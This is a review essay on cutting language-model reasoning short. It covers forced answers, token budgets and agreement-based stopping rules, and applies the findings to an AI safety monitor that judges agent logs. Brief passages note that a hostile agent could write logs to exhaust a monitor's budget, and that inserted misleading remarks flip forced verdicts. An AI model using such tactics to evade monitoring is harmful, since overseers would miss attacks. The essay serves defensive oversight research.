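An ideal reasoner can always keep the answer it already has, but a language model that continues reasoning may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) gives a way to calculate the value of stopping that allows for this. It compares a chain's stop-now accuracy ("commitment") with its eventual accuracy ("verdict"), which is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the same chain continues.

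Let $q_t$ be a chain's stop-now accuracy after $t$ steps and $e_t$ its eventual accuracy. Stopping gives a correct answer with probability $q_t$ and continuing gives one with probability $e_t$, so stopping gains $q_t-e_t$. When the chain ends, the answer available is the final answer and the two probabilities coincide. The gap between them at any earlier point must therefore equal the expected change in stop-now accuracy over the rest of the chain, with the sign reversed:

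$$q_t-e_t=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s\ge t}(q_{s+1}-q_s)\Big],$$

where the expectation is conditional on everything written so far. If the model is expected to lose 5 points of stop-now accuracy by continuing, stopping now gains exactly 5 points.

Tokens cost something too. If continuing takes $K$ more tokens and each has a price of $\lambda$ in units of accuracy, the value of continuing is

$$e_t-q_t-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[K].$$

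Suppose 600 more tokens would raise accuracy from 86% to 90%. Generating them is worthwhile if saving 100 tokens is worth less than two thirds of a percentage point of accuracy. This test is narrower than Russell and Wefald's definition because it compares stopping now only with running the chain to its end or its budget, not with stopping somewhere in between.

A company needs more than a forecast of eventual accuracy to decide when to stop a model's reasoning. Some researchers train models to produce such forecasts, often using as the training label the fraction of continuations from a given point that end correctly. An exact forecast of this kind is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Suppose the forecast is 50%, and the next paragraph of reasoning will move it to either 80% or 20%. The two must be equally likely, because if a rise were more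 likely, the forecast should already have been above 50%.

The forecast is already an average over every possible effect of continuing, including harm. Its expected change is therefore zero whether continuing helps or hurts, so a stable forecast is not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two chains, each 50% likely to end with a correct answer. The present answer is right 75% of the time in the first chain and 25% in the second, so stopping now raises accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first and lowers it by 25 in the second. A company that saw only the two forecasts could not tell these chains apart, so it would also need to estimate how accurate the present answer is at the same point.

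The martingale result applies to exact forecasts, and trained forecasts can behave differently. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity to forecast eventual accuracy, and found that the forecast's next revision was partly predictable. They could not determine whether this came from errors in the classifier or from information missing from its input.

### Tests at fixed points in a chain

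Zhou and colleagues measured the gap directly by running a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They forced an answer from a copy of each chain every 512 tokens. In every chain that had a correct forced answer by token 2,048, they selected the first point where the forced answer was correct, regardless of how the chain ended. They generated four new continuations from each of the resulting 379 points.

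Every forced answer at these points was correct, so continuing could not improve accuracy. It lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations ended correctly at 348 of the 379 points, and the errors came disproportionately from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had gone on to a wrong answer, only 47.9% of new continuations were correct, compared with 98.0% elsewhere.

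So further reasoning can lead the model from a correct answer to a wrong one, contrary to the classical assumption. But a company can't gain the 3.6 points without knowing which answers are correct, and the test leaves out chains that go from wrong to right when continued. A larger run, with eight chains for each of 367 problems, included both kinds of chain. Of its 2,936 chains, 100 had a correct answer at some checkpoint by token 2,048 but ended wrong, while 249 had no correct answer at those checkpoints but ended right.

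In another test, the researchers tried to make the model abandon a correct answer. At 90 of the 379 points, they inserted a remark into its reasoning claiming that it had made an error and that a wrong answer was correct. The wrong answer was usually one the model had given to the same problem in another run. Answers forced immediately after the remark were correct only 32.2% of the time and repeated the suggested answer 64.4% of the time. When the model kept reasoning, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 94.4% without the remark.

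Vague expressions of doubt had much less effect. When the inserted remark said only that an earlier step was mistaken and the model should start again, 91.7% of forced answers were still correct. The errors seem to come mainly from naming a specific wrong answer just before the reasoning is cut off.

This result is worrying for forced verdicts, since stopping right after the misleading remark lowered accuracy by about 61 points. A forced verdict can reflect a mistake the model was about to correct. For example, a monitor may well write "this looks like a routine backup" before checking whether it is, and a cut at that moment could turn the guess into the verdict. The experiment did not insert text into a monitor's reasoning, however, so the size of the effect on safety verdicts is unknown.

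Zhou and colleagues also asked how much accuracy ideal stopping could add. They used an answer key to stop each chain at its earliest correct checkpoint, or let it run to the end if it had none. This raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% on 110 held-out chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 77.5% to 80.0% on 80 chains from a 7-billion-parameter model. No rule that stops at the same checkpoints could gain more than these 1.8 and 2.5 points, and none of the practical rules the researchers replayed improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

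The ceilings are imprecise, because each gain amounts to two chains and both intervals start at zero. Still, they suggest that deliberately cutting reasoning short can do little to improve these models' accuracy. The main reason to do it would be to save tokens, since ideal stopping used 39% fewer.

### From mathematics to monitoring

These experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a monitor's task differs in ways that could change the balance between errors corrected and correct answers lost. At 512 tokens, only 30.0% of the smaller model's forced answers were correct, so further reasoning could correct many errors. In the invented test, a monitor that always answers "harmless" is already right on 95% of the logs, so there are far fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that further reasoning could change to wrong ones.

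Stop-now accuracy also depends on how the software asks for the answer. Zhou and colleagues closed the reasoning in 160 unfinished chains without adding a request for a final answer. In 69% of them, the model gave no final answer within 220 tokens and tended to keep reasoning. When it did answer, that answer and the forced one were either both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. Measurements of a monitor's stop-now accuracy would therefore have to use the company's exact wording and software.

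Accuracy also treats every error as equally bad. Suppose the company can stop its monitor at the same point on 1,000 logs, 50 of them harmful. If it stops, the monitor misses 20 harmful logs and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones, so it is 97% accurate. If it continues, the monitor misses 5 and wrongly flags 45, so it is 95% accurate. By the accuracy form of the identity, stopping is better by 2 points. But if each miss counts as 100 units of loss and each false alarm as 5, the total loss from errors is 2,050 units if the company stops and 725 if it continues.

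The identity can handle this because, as Zhou and colleagues note, it holds for any bounded score. The company could replace the probability of a correct verdict with the expected cost of the verdict, and continue whenever the expected saving exceeds the price of the tokens. This would require separate estimates of misses and false alarms, both for forced verdicts and for continued reasoning from the same points. The mathematics experiments don't provide these estimates.

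## Experiments that cut reasoning short and score the answer

Most experiments on truncated reasoning use questions with an agreed answer and measure plain accuracy, which counts every error equally. Researchers cut copies of a full reasoning chain at set points, force an answer from each copy and compare it with the full chain's answer.

Some researchers cut the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, as a working system would, and let any chain that finishes earlier keep its natural answer. Their reported accuracy therefore covers both natural and forced answers. Others cut at a fraction of each chain's length, such as half, and force every answer. No working system could do this, because a chain's length is unknown until it ends. Cutting at half might also remove 200 tokens from an easy question's chain and 10,000 from a hard one's.

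### Seven models on multiple-choice questions

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, tested fixed budgets on seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Plus and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. They collected 15,377 chains on five multiple-choice benchmarks. For five models, they switched reasoning off and forced an answer with a new request that showed the model its unfinished reasoning and asked for a letter and a confidence. For the other two, they closed the reasoning and added "Answer:", which is closer to ordinary budget forcing.

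| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Accuracy, natural and forced answers together | Cost, as a share of full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | 70.1% | 31.4% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 38.3% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 88.3% |
| Full run | 76.9% | 100% |

This looks like a performance profile with diminishing returns. The first 500 tokens add 12 points, and going from 1,500 to 16,000 adds only 5. A company might reasonably choose 1,500 tokens on this evidence, losing about 5 points to save over 60% of the cost.

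The 71.7% accuracy includes both forced answers and those the model gave naturally. About 42% of the chains reached the 1,500-token budget, and the forced answers to those questions were only about 56% correct.

Part of the reason is that questions with long chains are harder, so the models would have missed many of them anyway. A rough calculation separates this from the effect of the cut. Answers from chains that finish on their own are the same with and without the budget, so the whole 5-point loss comes from the chains that reached it, about 45% of chains in the average pairing of model and benchmark. Letting those chains finish would therefore have raised accuracy on their questions by around 12 points, to a little under 70%.

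The loss also varied greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Chains without a natural answer by 1,500 tokens | Full run | With forced answers | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 64% | 88.3% | 72.9% | 15.4 |
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level, many fields | 50% | 66.3% | 59.7% | 6.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | many subjects | 27% | 86.1% | 84.3% | 1.8 |
| MedXpertQA | expert medicine | 64% | 48.9% | 47.5% | 1.4 |
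| MedQA | medical exams | 20% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 1.0 |

GPQA-Diamond and MedXpertQA had the same truncation rate, but the budget reduced accuracy eleven times as much on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. So a company can't work out the loss in accuracy from the truncation rate alone. It also needs to know how much the missing reasoning would have contributed.

### A second model reading the same unfinished text

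Wang and colleagues also gave the unfinished reasoning to Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI. Jev takes a question, a fixed list of options and any supporting text, and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. On the questions where reasoning was cut off at 1,500 tokens, about 65% of Jev's answers were correct, compared with about 56% of the reasoning models' own forced answers.

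The amount of text each model received does not explain this gap.

| Who answers | Given all the unfinished reasoning | Given only the last 1,000 tokens or so |
|---|---|---|
| The original reasoning model, forced | 56.4% | 57.0% |
| Jev | 64.8% | 65.0% |

The unfinished text may often contain enough evidence for a correct answer, which the original model fails to use when forced to answer. If so, many bad forced verdicts would occur because the model misreads what it has already written, not because its reasoning is faulty, and asking for the verdict in a better way might fix them.

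The comparison doesn't establish this, because Jev is a different model with its own knowledge. Given only the questions, Jev was right 68.0% of the time across the five benchmarks, while the reasoning models were right 53.4%. Some of Jev's lead on the cut questions may therefore come from answers it would have given without reading the chain.

A control with another reader makes this more likely. The researchers gave the same text to GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose OpenAI model whose accuracy without the reasoning was 54 to 55%, close to that of the reasoning models. On questions where the reasoning was cut short, Luna was only about 2 points more accurate than the forced answers. If the main problem were that models misread their own unfinished reasoning, Luna would probably have gained more.

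The way of asking for an answer also differed. Across all questions at 1,500 tokens, Jev led the five models that received a new request by 2.9 points. It led GPT-OSS 120B, one of the two models whose reasoning the researchers closed without a new request, by 10.3 points. The larger gap could be due to GPT-OSS or to the method, and later experiments on the wording of the request are relevant to this question. To isolate the cause, researchers would need one model to answer the same request from the same text both as the interrupted author and as an outside reader.

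Unfinished reasoning can also mislead a reader. When Jev received the first tenth of a chain, 6.2% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong, compared with its answers to the bare questions. With the full chain, the figures were 14.4% and 5.2%. The net gain grew from 2.5 to 9.2 percentage points, even though the full chain also caused more new errors.

These tests also suggest why the same truncation rate did so much more harm on GPQA-Diamond. The first tenth of the chain raised Jev's accuracy by 8.6 points on MedXpertQA but lowered it by 0.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, where the full chain raised it by 10.9 points. The medical chains seem to bring up the relevant facts early, whereas the science chains need a calculation that yields its result late. The monitor in the invented case is more like the science chains because it reaches the suspicious upload late.

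### Cutting at a fraction of the chain

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about early cuts. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, they cut short the reasoning chains of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the 500 competition problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. They then inserted a sentence in the model's voice claiming that it had enough information to answer. Of the problems the model had solved with the full chain, it still solved over 90% with three quarters of the chain, about 75% with half, and nearly 50% with a quarter.

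Han and colleagues conclude that models gather most of the crucial information early. That seems fair when only the last quarter of a chain is cut, since that part was mostly unnecessary, but it is less convincing when the chain is cut at the halfway point, which loses one correct answer in four.

They also found that the model sometimes got a problem right after a cut when the full chain had got it wrong, and that this happened more often with earlier cuts. They attribute this to redundant reasoning that misleads the model. Some of these corrections may be due to chance, though. An answer that starts out wrong can only stay wrong or improve, so a second full run would probably correct a few as well.

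There are also fewer wrong answers to repair than correct answers to lose. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems with full reasoning. If cutting its reasoning in half makes it miss a quarter of those 80 and solve a fifth of the other 20, it loses 20 correct answers and gains 4, so its accuracy falls to 64%.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu and colleagues cut reasoning chains at five points, from 10% to 90% of their length, on school arithmetic, MATH-500, the AIME (a US mathematics competition) and programming problems. They found almost anytime behaviour, with accuracy generally rising as the cut moved later. The exceptions included Magistral-Small-1.2 on the AIME, and programming problems on which a late cut gave slightly higher accuracy than no cut. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters did about equally well after a cut, except on the AIME, where larger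 models did better.

These curves make early cuts look somewhat better than they are, because the models often continued to reason in their answers. Wu and colleagues point out that plots of accuracy against reasoning tokens leave out this extra computation. Asking for terse reasoning did not prevent it. When Qwen3-8B was prompted to write very short drafts and its reasoning was cut at 30%, its answers were still 1.4 times their normal length on the AIME and 6.3 times on programming problems.

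*OS-Pruner* (2026) reports the same behaviour in models stopped very early, but not in GPT-OSS-20B, which gave only a final answer when told to. It also describes a full reasoning chain on a polynomial problem in which the model reminded itself how to multiply polynomials but left the multiplication for the answer. A monitor restricted to one label would therefore probably do worse than models that are allowed to write freely after the cut.

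In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning chains on MATH-500 after the first 10%, then compared forcing an immediate answer with letting the model continue freely eight times. The forced answer was right on 34% of the problems. On 70% of the problems, at least six of the eight continuations were right.

For instance, on the sum $1-2+3-4+\dots+99-100$, the forced answer was 50, while all eight continuations gave the correct answer, −50. On another problem, the model returned the result of its first step, 4, instead of the final answer, 256. Wang and Zhu interpret such cases to mean that a model has the answer before it can output it.

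This interpretation is probably too strong, because a model continuing from the 10% point can generate the other 90% of the reasoning. A correct answer then shows that the model could still reach it, but not that the model already had it. When Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the tokens in these early fragments with random ones, the continuations were only 2.8 points less accurate. They take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but a model working out the problem afresh from the question would also be little affected.

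A wrong answer forced 10% of the way through a chain is weak evidence about whether the model can solve the problem, and it may be an intermediate value. The gap between letting the model continue and forcing an answer shrank to less than 5 points by the 70% mark. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which gave partial chains to other models, found that when a forced answer becomes useful depends on the task. On the AIME and on logic puzzles, forced answers stayed poor until late in the chain.

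### Combining finished and unfinished chains

Nie and colleagues write the earlier formula for overall accuracy, $A(b)$, as

$$\text{Acc}(b)=\alpha_c\,F_L(b)+\alpha_t\,\bigl(1-F_L(b)\bigr),$$

where $F_L(b)$ is the share of chains that finish within budget $b$, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_t$ are the accuracies of finished and truncated chains.

Their earlier figures for school arithmetic problems (the GSM8K benchmark), with a shared cap of 512 tokens, give

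$$0.374\times 99.0\%+0.626\times 31.8\%=56.9\%.$$

If only 30% of chains were truncated and the two accuracies stayed the same, the result would be

$$0.70\times 99.0\%+0.30\times 31.8\%\approx 79\%.$$

An accuracy of 79% would be an average over two very different groups of answers. Seven in ten would be nearly certain to be right, and the other three would be wrong about two times in three. Since the software knows which chains it truncated, it could easily label the two groups separately.

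In practice the two accuracies change with the budget, but Nie and colleagues found that the formula still predicts well from small samples. Using pilot runs on 50 GSM8K problems, they predicted accuracy across budgets with a typical error of about 3.5 points. A company couldn't do the same with 50 of its agents' logs, because if 5% of logs are harmful, the sample would contain two or three attacks, far too few to estimate recall.

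The formula also gives the point at which reasoning starts to pay. The same Qwen model with reasoning switched off scored 93.1% on GSM8K under the 512-token cap. For the reasoning mode to match that, the share of finished chains would have to be

$$F_L=\frac{93.1-31.8}{99.0-31.8}\approx 91\%.$$

With fewer chains finishing than this, the company would do better to switch reasoning off.

### When a cut chain does worse than no reasoning

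Other studies have found that cut reasoning does worse than no reasoning on harder problems. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) limited four commercial models to between 10% and 70% of the tokens they normally used on AIME problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% with half its usual tokens, compared with 53% when prompted to answer directly. Gemini 3 Flash solved 17% with a tenth of its usual tokens and 67% without reasoning. Grok 4.1 lost little accuracy, solving 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens.

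Su and colleagues describe no step that closes the reasoning and requests an answer, so their results don't establish their suggestion that incomplete chains actively mislead models. A model that hits the limit in the middle of a calculation may have given no answer, which counts as wrong. The test also seems to have been small, since all the reported AIME percentages fit a set of 30 problems. In a set that size, 17% would be five correct answers.

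The same doubt applies to *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that reasons about images. On MMMU, a benchmark of picture-based questions from many academic subjects, the model scored 68.9% with reasoning switched off and 61.6% with reasoning on and a cap of 1,024 tokens. It needed more than 2,000 tokens to score higher with reasoning than without it, and it reached 76.0% with 16,000. The cap applied to everything the model generated, and the report does not mention forcing an answer.

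*An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of cap in 30 models. One stopped generation at the limit, and the other interrupted the model 25 tokens earlier with the message "Time's Up!" and a request for the final answer. Models consistently scored higher with the request on GSM8K and MATH-500, until the budget was large enough for most chains to finish. So in studies without such a request, much of the lost accuracy probably comes from missing answers rather than misleading reasoning.

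In *S1Arena-MM*, DiffusionGemma was more than 13 points less accurate on both images and video with 128 tokens of reasoning than with none. Unreadable answers can't explain this drop, because the software closes the cut reasoning and reads the probability of each permitted answer, so every question gets an answer. This may be an unusually bad case, since DiffusionGemma, unlike most language models, generates text by gradually refining it.

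| Study and condition | What happened at the cap | Cut reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 at half its usual tokens | No forced answer described | 17% | 53% |
| *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report*, 1,024 tokens | No forced answer described | 61.6% | 68.9% |
| Nie and colleagues, 512 tokens | Software searched the unfinished text for an answer | 56.9% | 93.1% |
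| *S1Arena-MM*, DiffusionGemma at 128 tokens | Reasoning closed, label probabilities read | over 13 points lower | – |
| Wang and colleagues, 500 tokens | Model asked for a letter | 65.5% | 53.4% |

Wang and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, perhaps partly because the studies differ in what counts as "no reasoning". In their test, the model had to reply with little more than a letter. In Nie and colleagues' test, the model with reasoning switched off still wrote 152 tokens on average, enough for a short worked solution. Skywork's wrote 263. These last two studies compare a long, truncated solution with a short, finished one, so it isn't surprising that the short one often scored higher.

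The share of the chain removed also matters. At 512 tokens, fewer than 1% of the chains from a larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had finished, and the model scored 18.4% with reasoning and 95.5% without. The larger model wrote longer chains, so the same cap removed more of its work; it was not worse at arithmetic. A company that upgrades its monitor but keeps the old token budget could run into the same problem.

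None of this explains why Grok 4.1 did so well with a tenth of its usual tokens. Perhaps it states a provisional answer early, or can adapt to a tight limit, but Su and colleagues leave the question open. For now, a company can't predict how one model will respond to having its reasoning cut short from the way another model did, so it has to test its own.

### Why accuracy can fall when no answer gets worse

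Researchers often plot how accurate forced answers are at each budget, counting only the chains still running. Accuracy tends to fall at long budgets, which looks like evidence that too much reasoning makes answers worse.

Accuracy among the chains still running can fall even when no chain's answer changes. Suppose four chains are running and three would give a correct answer if stopped now, so accuracy is 75%. If two of those three then finish, one chain that would answer correctly and one that would answer wrongly remain, so accuracy falls to 50%. This is a survivorship effect, in which a group's average changes because some members have left.

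Zhou and colleagues split the fall into its two sources. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the answer forced at budget $T$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let $\tau$ be the length at which a chain ends, and let $M(T)$ be the average of $A(T)$ over the chains still running. For a later budget $T'$,

$$M(T')-M(T)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T')-A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']}_{\text{answers changing}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']-\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T]}_{\text{chains leaving}}.$$

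The first part follows the same chains from one budget to the next. The second part uses answers from the earlier budget to compare the chains still running at the later budget with all the chains that were running at the earlier one. In the example with four chains, the first part is zero and the second is −25 points.

The experiment forced answers from six small reasoning models on MATH-500 every 512 tokens between 2,048 and 4,096. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

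| Model | Accuracy among running chains | Due to answers changing | Due to chains leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

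In every model, the answers of the chains that kept running improved. Accuracy among running chains fell in five of the six models only because chains with correct answers tended to finish and were no longer counted. The pattern also held for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a harder set of olympiad problems. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy among its running chains fell by 28.6 points between 4,096 tokens and the limit, and the loss of finished chains accounted for more than the whole fall. Changes to the remaining chains' answers raised accuracy by an estimated 7.9 points, but the interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so they may have lowered it slightly.

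Further reasoning helps on balance, since models correct more wrong answers than they abandon correct ones. Even so, in most of these models, answers forced at long budgets were less likely to be right, whatever the reason. A company should therefore use how accuracy changes within the same chains to decide whether a larger budget would help, and the accuracy of all chains cut at the budget to decide how far to trust the verdicts.

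### From exam questions to safety verdicts

Poor results on exam questions are a useful warning for oversight, and they are stronger evidence than good results. If a model returns no readable answer letter after its reasoning is cut short, it will probably have trouble returning a readable verdict too, and researchers can discover this easily because the exam answers are known.

One reason is that the models bring so much knowledge to these questions. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested got 53.4% right without any reasoning, and they accept that the models may have seen some of the public benchmark questions before. A monitor won't have seen the new agent log it is judging, so it may have much less to fall back on when its reasoning is cut short.

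Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also can't be used to detect a lean towards the safe-looking answer, because an option like "B" is not a default in the way that "harmless" is. Benchmark authors don't write questions to exhaust a model's reasoning budget, but a hostile agent might write its logs to do so.

*S1Arena-MM* comes closer to oversight, since its tasks include spotting hateful memes and spoofed voices and judging whether a generated video matches its prompt. Its averages mix these with many other decisions, so they don't give a monitor's recall, but they do raise a concern about the probabilities a monitor reports. The benchmark scores these with the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the reported probabilities and the truth, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The most accurate models were more accurate with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning than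 with none, but the Brier score got worse in 10 of 13 models on images and 12 of 13 on video.

This can happen when a model makes fewer errors but is more confident in those it makes. A wrong "harmless" at 60% confidence adds 0.72 to the Brier score, while one at 99% adds 1.96. The difference matters to the company in the earlier example, which flags any log with a probability of harm above 4.8%. At 60% confidence in "harmless", the probability of harm is still 40%, so the company catches the attack. At 99% confidence, it is only 1%, so the company misses the attack.

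## Experiments that ask an unfinished chain for its answer repeatedly

Suppose the company forces a verdict from its monitor at 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 tokens and gets "harmless" every time. All four verdicts came before the monitor had examined the upload, the only step that matters, so their agreement can make them look more trustworthy than they are. The monitor might already have formed a view that it would have kept, or "harmless" might just be the label it gives when forced to answer before it has found anything.

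Several token-saving methods depend on the first interpretation. They repeatedly prompt the model for an answer before its chain of reasoning is finished, and stop the reasoning once the answers agree.

### Rules that stop when the answers agree

CertaIndex, which Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, interrupts the chain at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens. The software inserts the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and a request for the final answer. It records the answer, deletes the interruption and lets the model continue from where it was. If $y_k$ is the answer to request $k$, the rule computes the share of the last $w$ answers that match it,

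$$C_k=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[y_j=y_k],$$

and stops when this share reaches a threshold. It ignores answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm".

Fu and colleagues report that the rule saved 11 to 29% of tokens on competition mathematics with no loss of accuracy. They also offer a proof that stopping is safe, but it assumes most of what it needs to show, namely that once the distribution of answers has stayed the same for long enough, it will never change again.

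Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, ask the model for its answer after every sentence of reasoning and stop when a fixed number of answers in a row are identical. They first measured how far through a chain the answer stops changing. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this point was typically near the start on factual questions, around 80% of the way through on MATH-500, and near 90% on the AIME. But they needed the finished chains to find it. A stopping rule applied during reasoning has only the answers so far, which can't show whether the answer will change later.

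Their results for the same model show how much this matters.

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Stopping on agreement | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 77% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |

The rule works when reasoning contributes little but fails badly when it contributes a lot. Liu and Wang acknowledge that agreement may be too shallow a signal for complex problems.

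### A model that answered 37 ten times

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) looked at what these early agreements consist of in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. For each problem, they forced answers from copies of one full chain, usually every 64 tokens, so it is known how the chain continued after each early answer. Most of the work used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

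On one MATH-500 problem, the smaller model, a distillation of DeepSeek-R1, answered 37 to ten requests in a row, but reached the correct answer, 46, when allowed to continue. A rule that stops after three matching answers would have returned 37 at token 256. Requiring eight matching answers would also have returned 37, while requiring twelve would have avoided that error in this run.

Longer runs occur too. When asked for a cosine whose correct value is −24/25, the model answered 0 to the first 27 requests, from token 64 to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token chain, and still finished with the right answer. It almost certainly had not calculated the 0, since it first gave that answer after only 64 tokens. When asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, it answered "D" from token 384 to token 1,600, although the question offered no options, presumably because it was completing the request in a format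 familiar from multiple-choice tests.

Stopping early sometimes loses nothing. On another problem, the model settled early on 52 and ended at 154. Both answers were wrong, so stopping at 52 would only have saved tokens.

These problems follow a common pattern. Three matching answers without a hesitation word appeared in 1,477 of 1,500 chains from the same model on MATH-500. The first such agreement was correct 50.5% of the time, while the same chains were correct 90.7% of the time when run to the end. On a broader set with both models and no check for hesitation words, half of the first agreements came within the first tenth of the chain. Agreement that first appeared around the middle of a chain was correct 77% of the time, so later agreement is better evidence, but stopping then skips less of the chain.

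Chains whose last five answers matched were correct 90.4% of the time, no better than the 90.7% for all chains. Mo and colleagues cite the 90.4% as evidence that agreement does track correctness once a chain has finished. Only the 186 chains that gave the same answer from beginning to end did clearly better than chains in general, at 97.8%, and they were probably working on the easy problems.

### Changing the wording of the request

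If a model has settled on an answer, two differently worded requests should produce the same one. Mo and colleagues tested this by trying two requests on the same unfinished text, a plain request for a boxed answer and the CertaIndex sentence. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third.

Fu and colleagues had written that the exact phrasing "is not critical". On average they were right, since the accuracy of the two wordings differed by only 0.9 points over 46,360 pairs. But for a particular unfinished chain, the wording often determined the answer. When that happened, the model had not settled on an answer, though it might have had two candidates rather than none.

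Two annotators also labelled by hand all 134 cases from an exploratory run in which repeated answers had agreed on a wrong value.

| What the wrong answer was | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An answer the model had not converged on, such as an intermediate value or a guess | 76 | 56.7% |
| A wrong answer the model had settled on | 33 | 24.6% |
| A product of the request's format, such as an option letter | 25 | 18.7% |

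These shares come from one model on one benchmark, with a limit of 3,072 tokens and a rule that required only a short run of matching answers. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions make unfinished answers more likely. A stricter rule would therefore probably give a higher share of settled errors.

Still, when a company investigates a bad forced verdict, it is useful to know whether the monitor had settled on its answer, which the verdict alone doesn't show. If the monitor had settled on "harmless", more tokens wouldn't have helped, and the company needs a better monitor or better instructions. If "harmless" was only a placeholder, a larger token budget might have been enough. This was the pattern with planted wrong answers, which models repeated when forced to answer at once but mostly corrected when they could continue.

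### Why repeated answers are not separate votes

Agreement is good evidence in a different method, called self-consistency, where the software generates several chains independently and takes the most common answer. Suppose a monitor judges a certain kind of log correctly 70% of the time, and five independent runs on one such log all return the same verdict. All five are right with probability $0.7^5$ and all five are wrong with probability $0.3^5$, so the probability that the shared verdict is correct is

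$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5+0.3^5}\approx 98.6\%.$$

Suppose the company asks for a verdict five times during a single run. Each request contains the same text as the one before, plus a few more sentences. If the early reasoning contains a mistake, or hasn't reached the upload yet, all five verdicts share the defect. In the extreme case where the later verdicts always match the first, five matching verdicts are correct 70% of the time, the same as a single verdict.

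Real cases lie between these extremes. Separate runs of the same model share its systematic errors, so 98.6% is too optimistic. But a single chain does sometimes change its answer, so an answer that stays the same across several requests provides some evidence. Mo and colleagues didn't vary the degree of dependence directly, but offer a structural argument about it alongside the wording test and the labelled errors.

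### Searching for a rule that works

Mo and colleagues tested stricter agreement requirements on 3,420 chains. They asked for an answer every 128 tokens and changed only how many matching answers in a row the rule required.

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the model later changed | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
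| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Stricter stopping rules produce fewer bad stops, but their share levels off near 7% while the saving almost disappears. When the rule required twelve matching answers, 216 stops fell on an answer the model later changed. In 155 of these the model would have gone from wrong to right, in 16 from right to wrong, and in 45 from one wrong answer to another. Some imbalance is inevitable when most chains end correctly, but stopping early still prevented 155 corrections.

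They then tested 3,520 stopping rules, varying how many recent answers were compared, what share of them had to match, how often the model was asked for an answer, and how early it could be stopped. Before looking at the results, they set three standards: lose at most 1 point of accuracy and save at least 10% of tokens, lose at most 2 points and save at least 20%, or lose at most 3.5 points and save at least 30%. Each standard also required savings in most of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed. No rule met any of the standards on the problems set aside for choosing a rule. Only 40 rules lost at most 1 point of accuracy, and the best of those saved 0.2% of tokens.

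How far the rules fell short depends on how the results are averaged. The researchers gave each of the 18 combinations equal weight, including some with only six or eight problems. When they weighted every problem equally instead, still no rule passed, but the best rule within 1 point saved 9.1%, close to the 10% standard. The search covered only rules based on agreement and left out learned stopping rules and rules with statistical guarantees.

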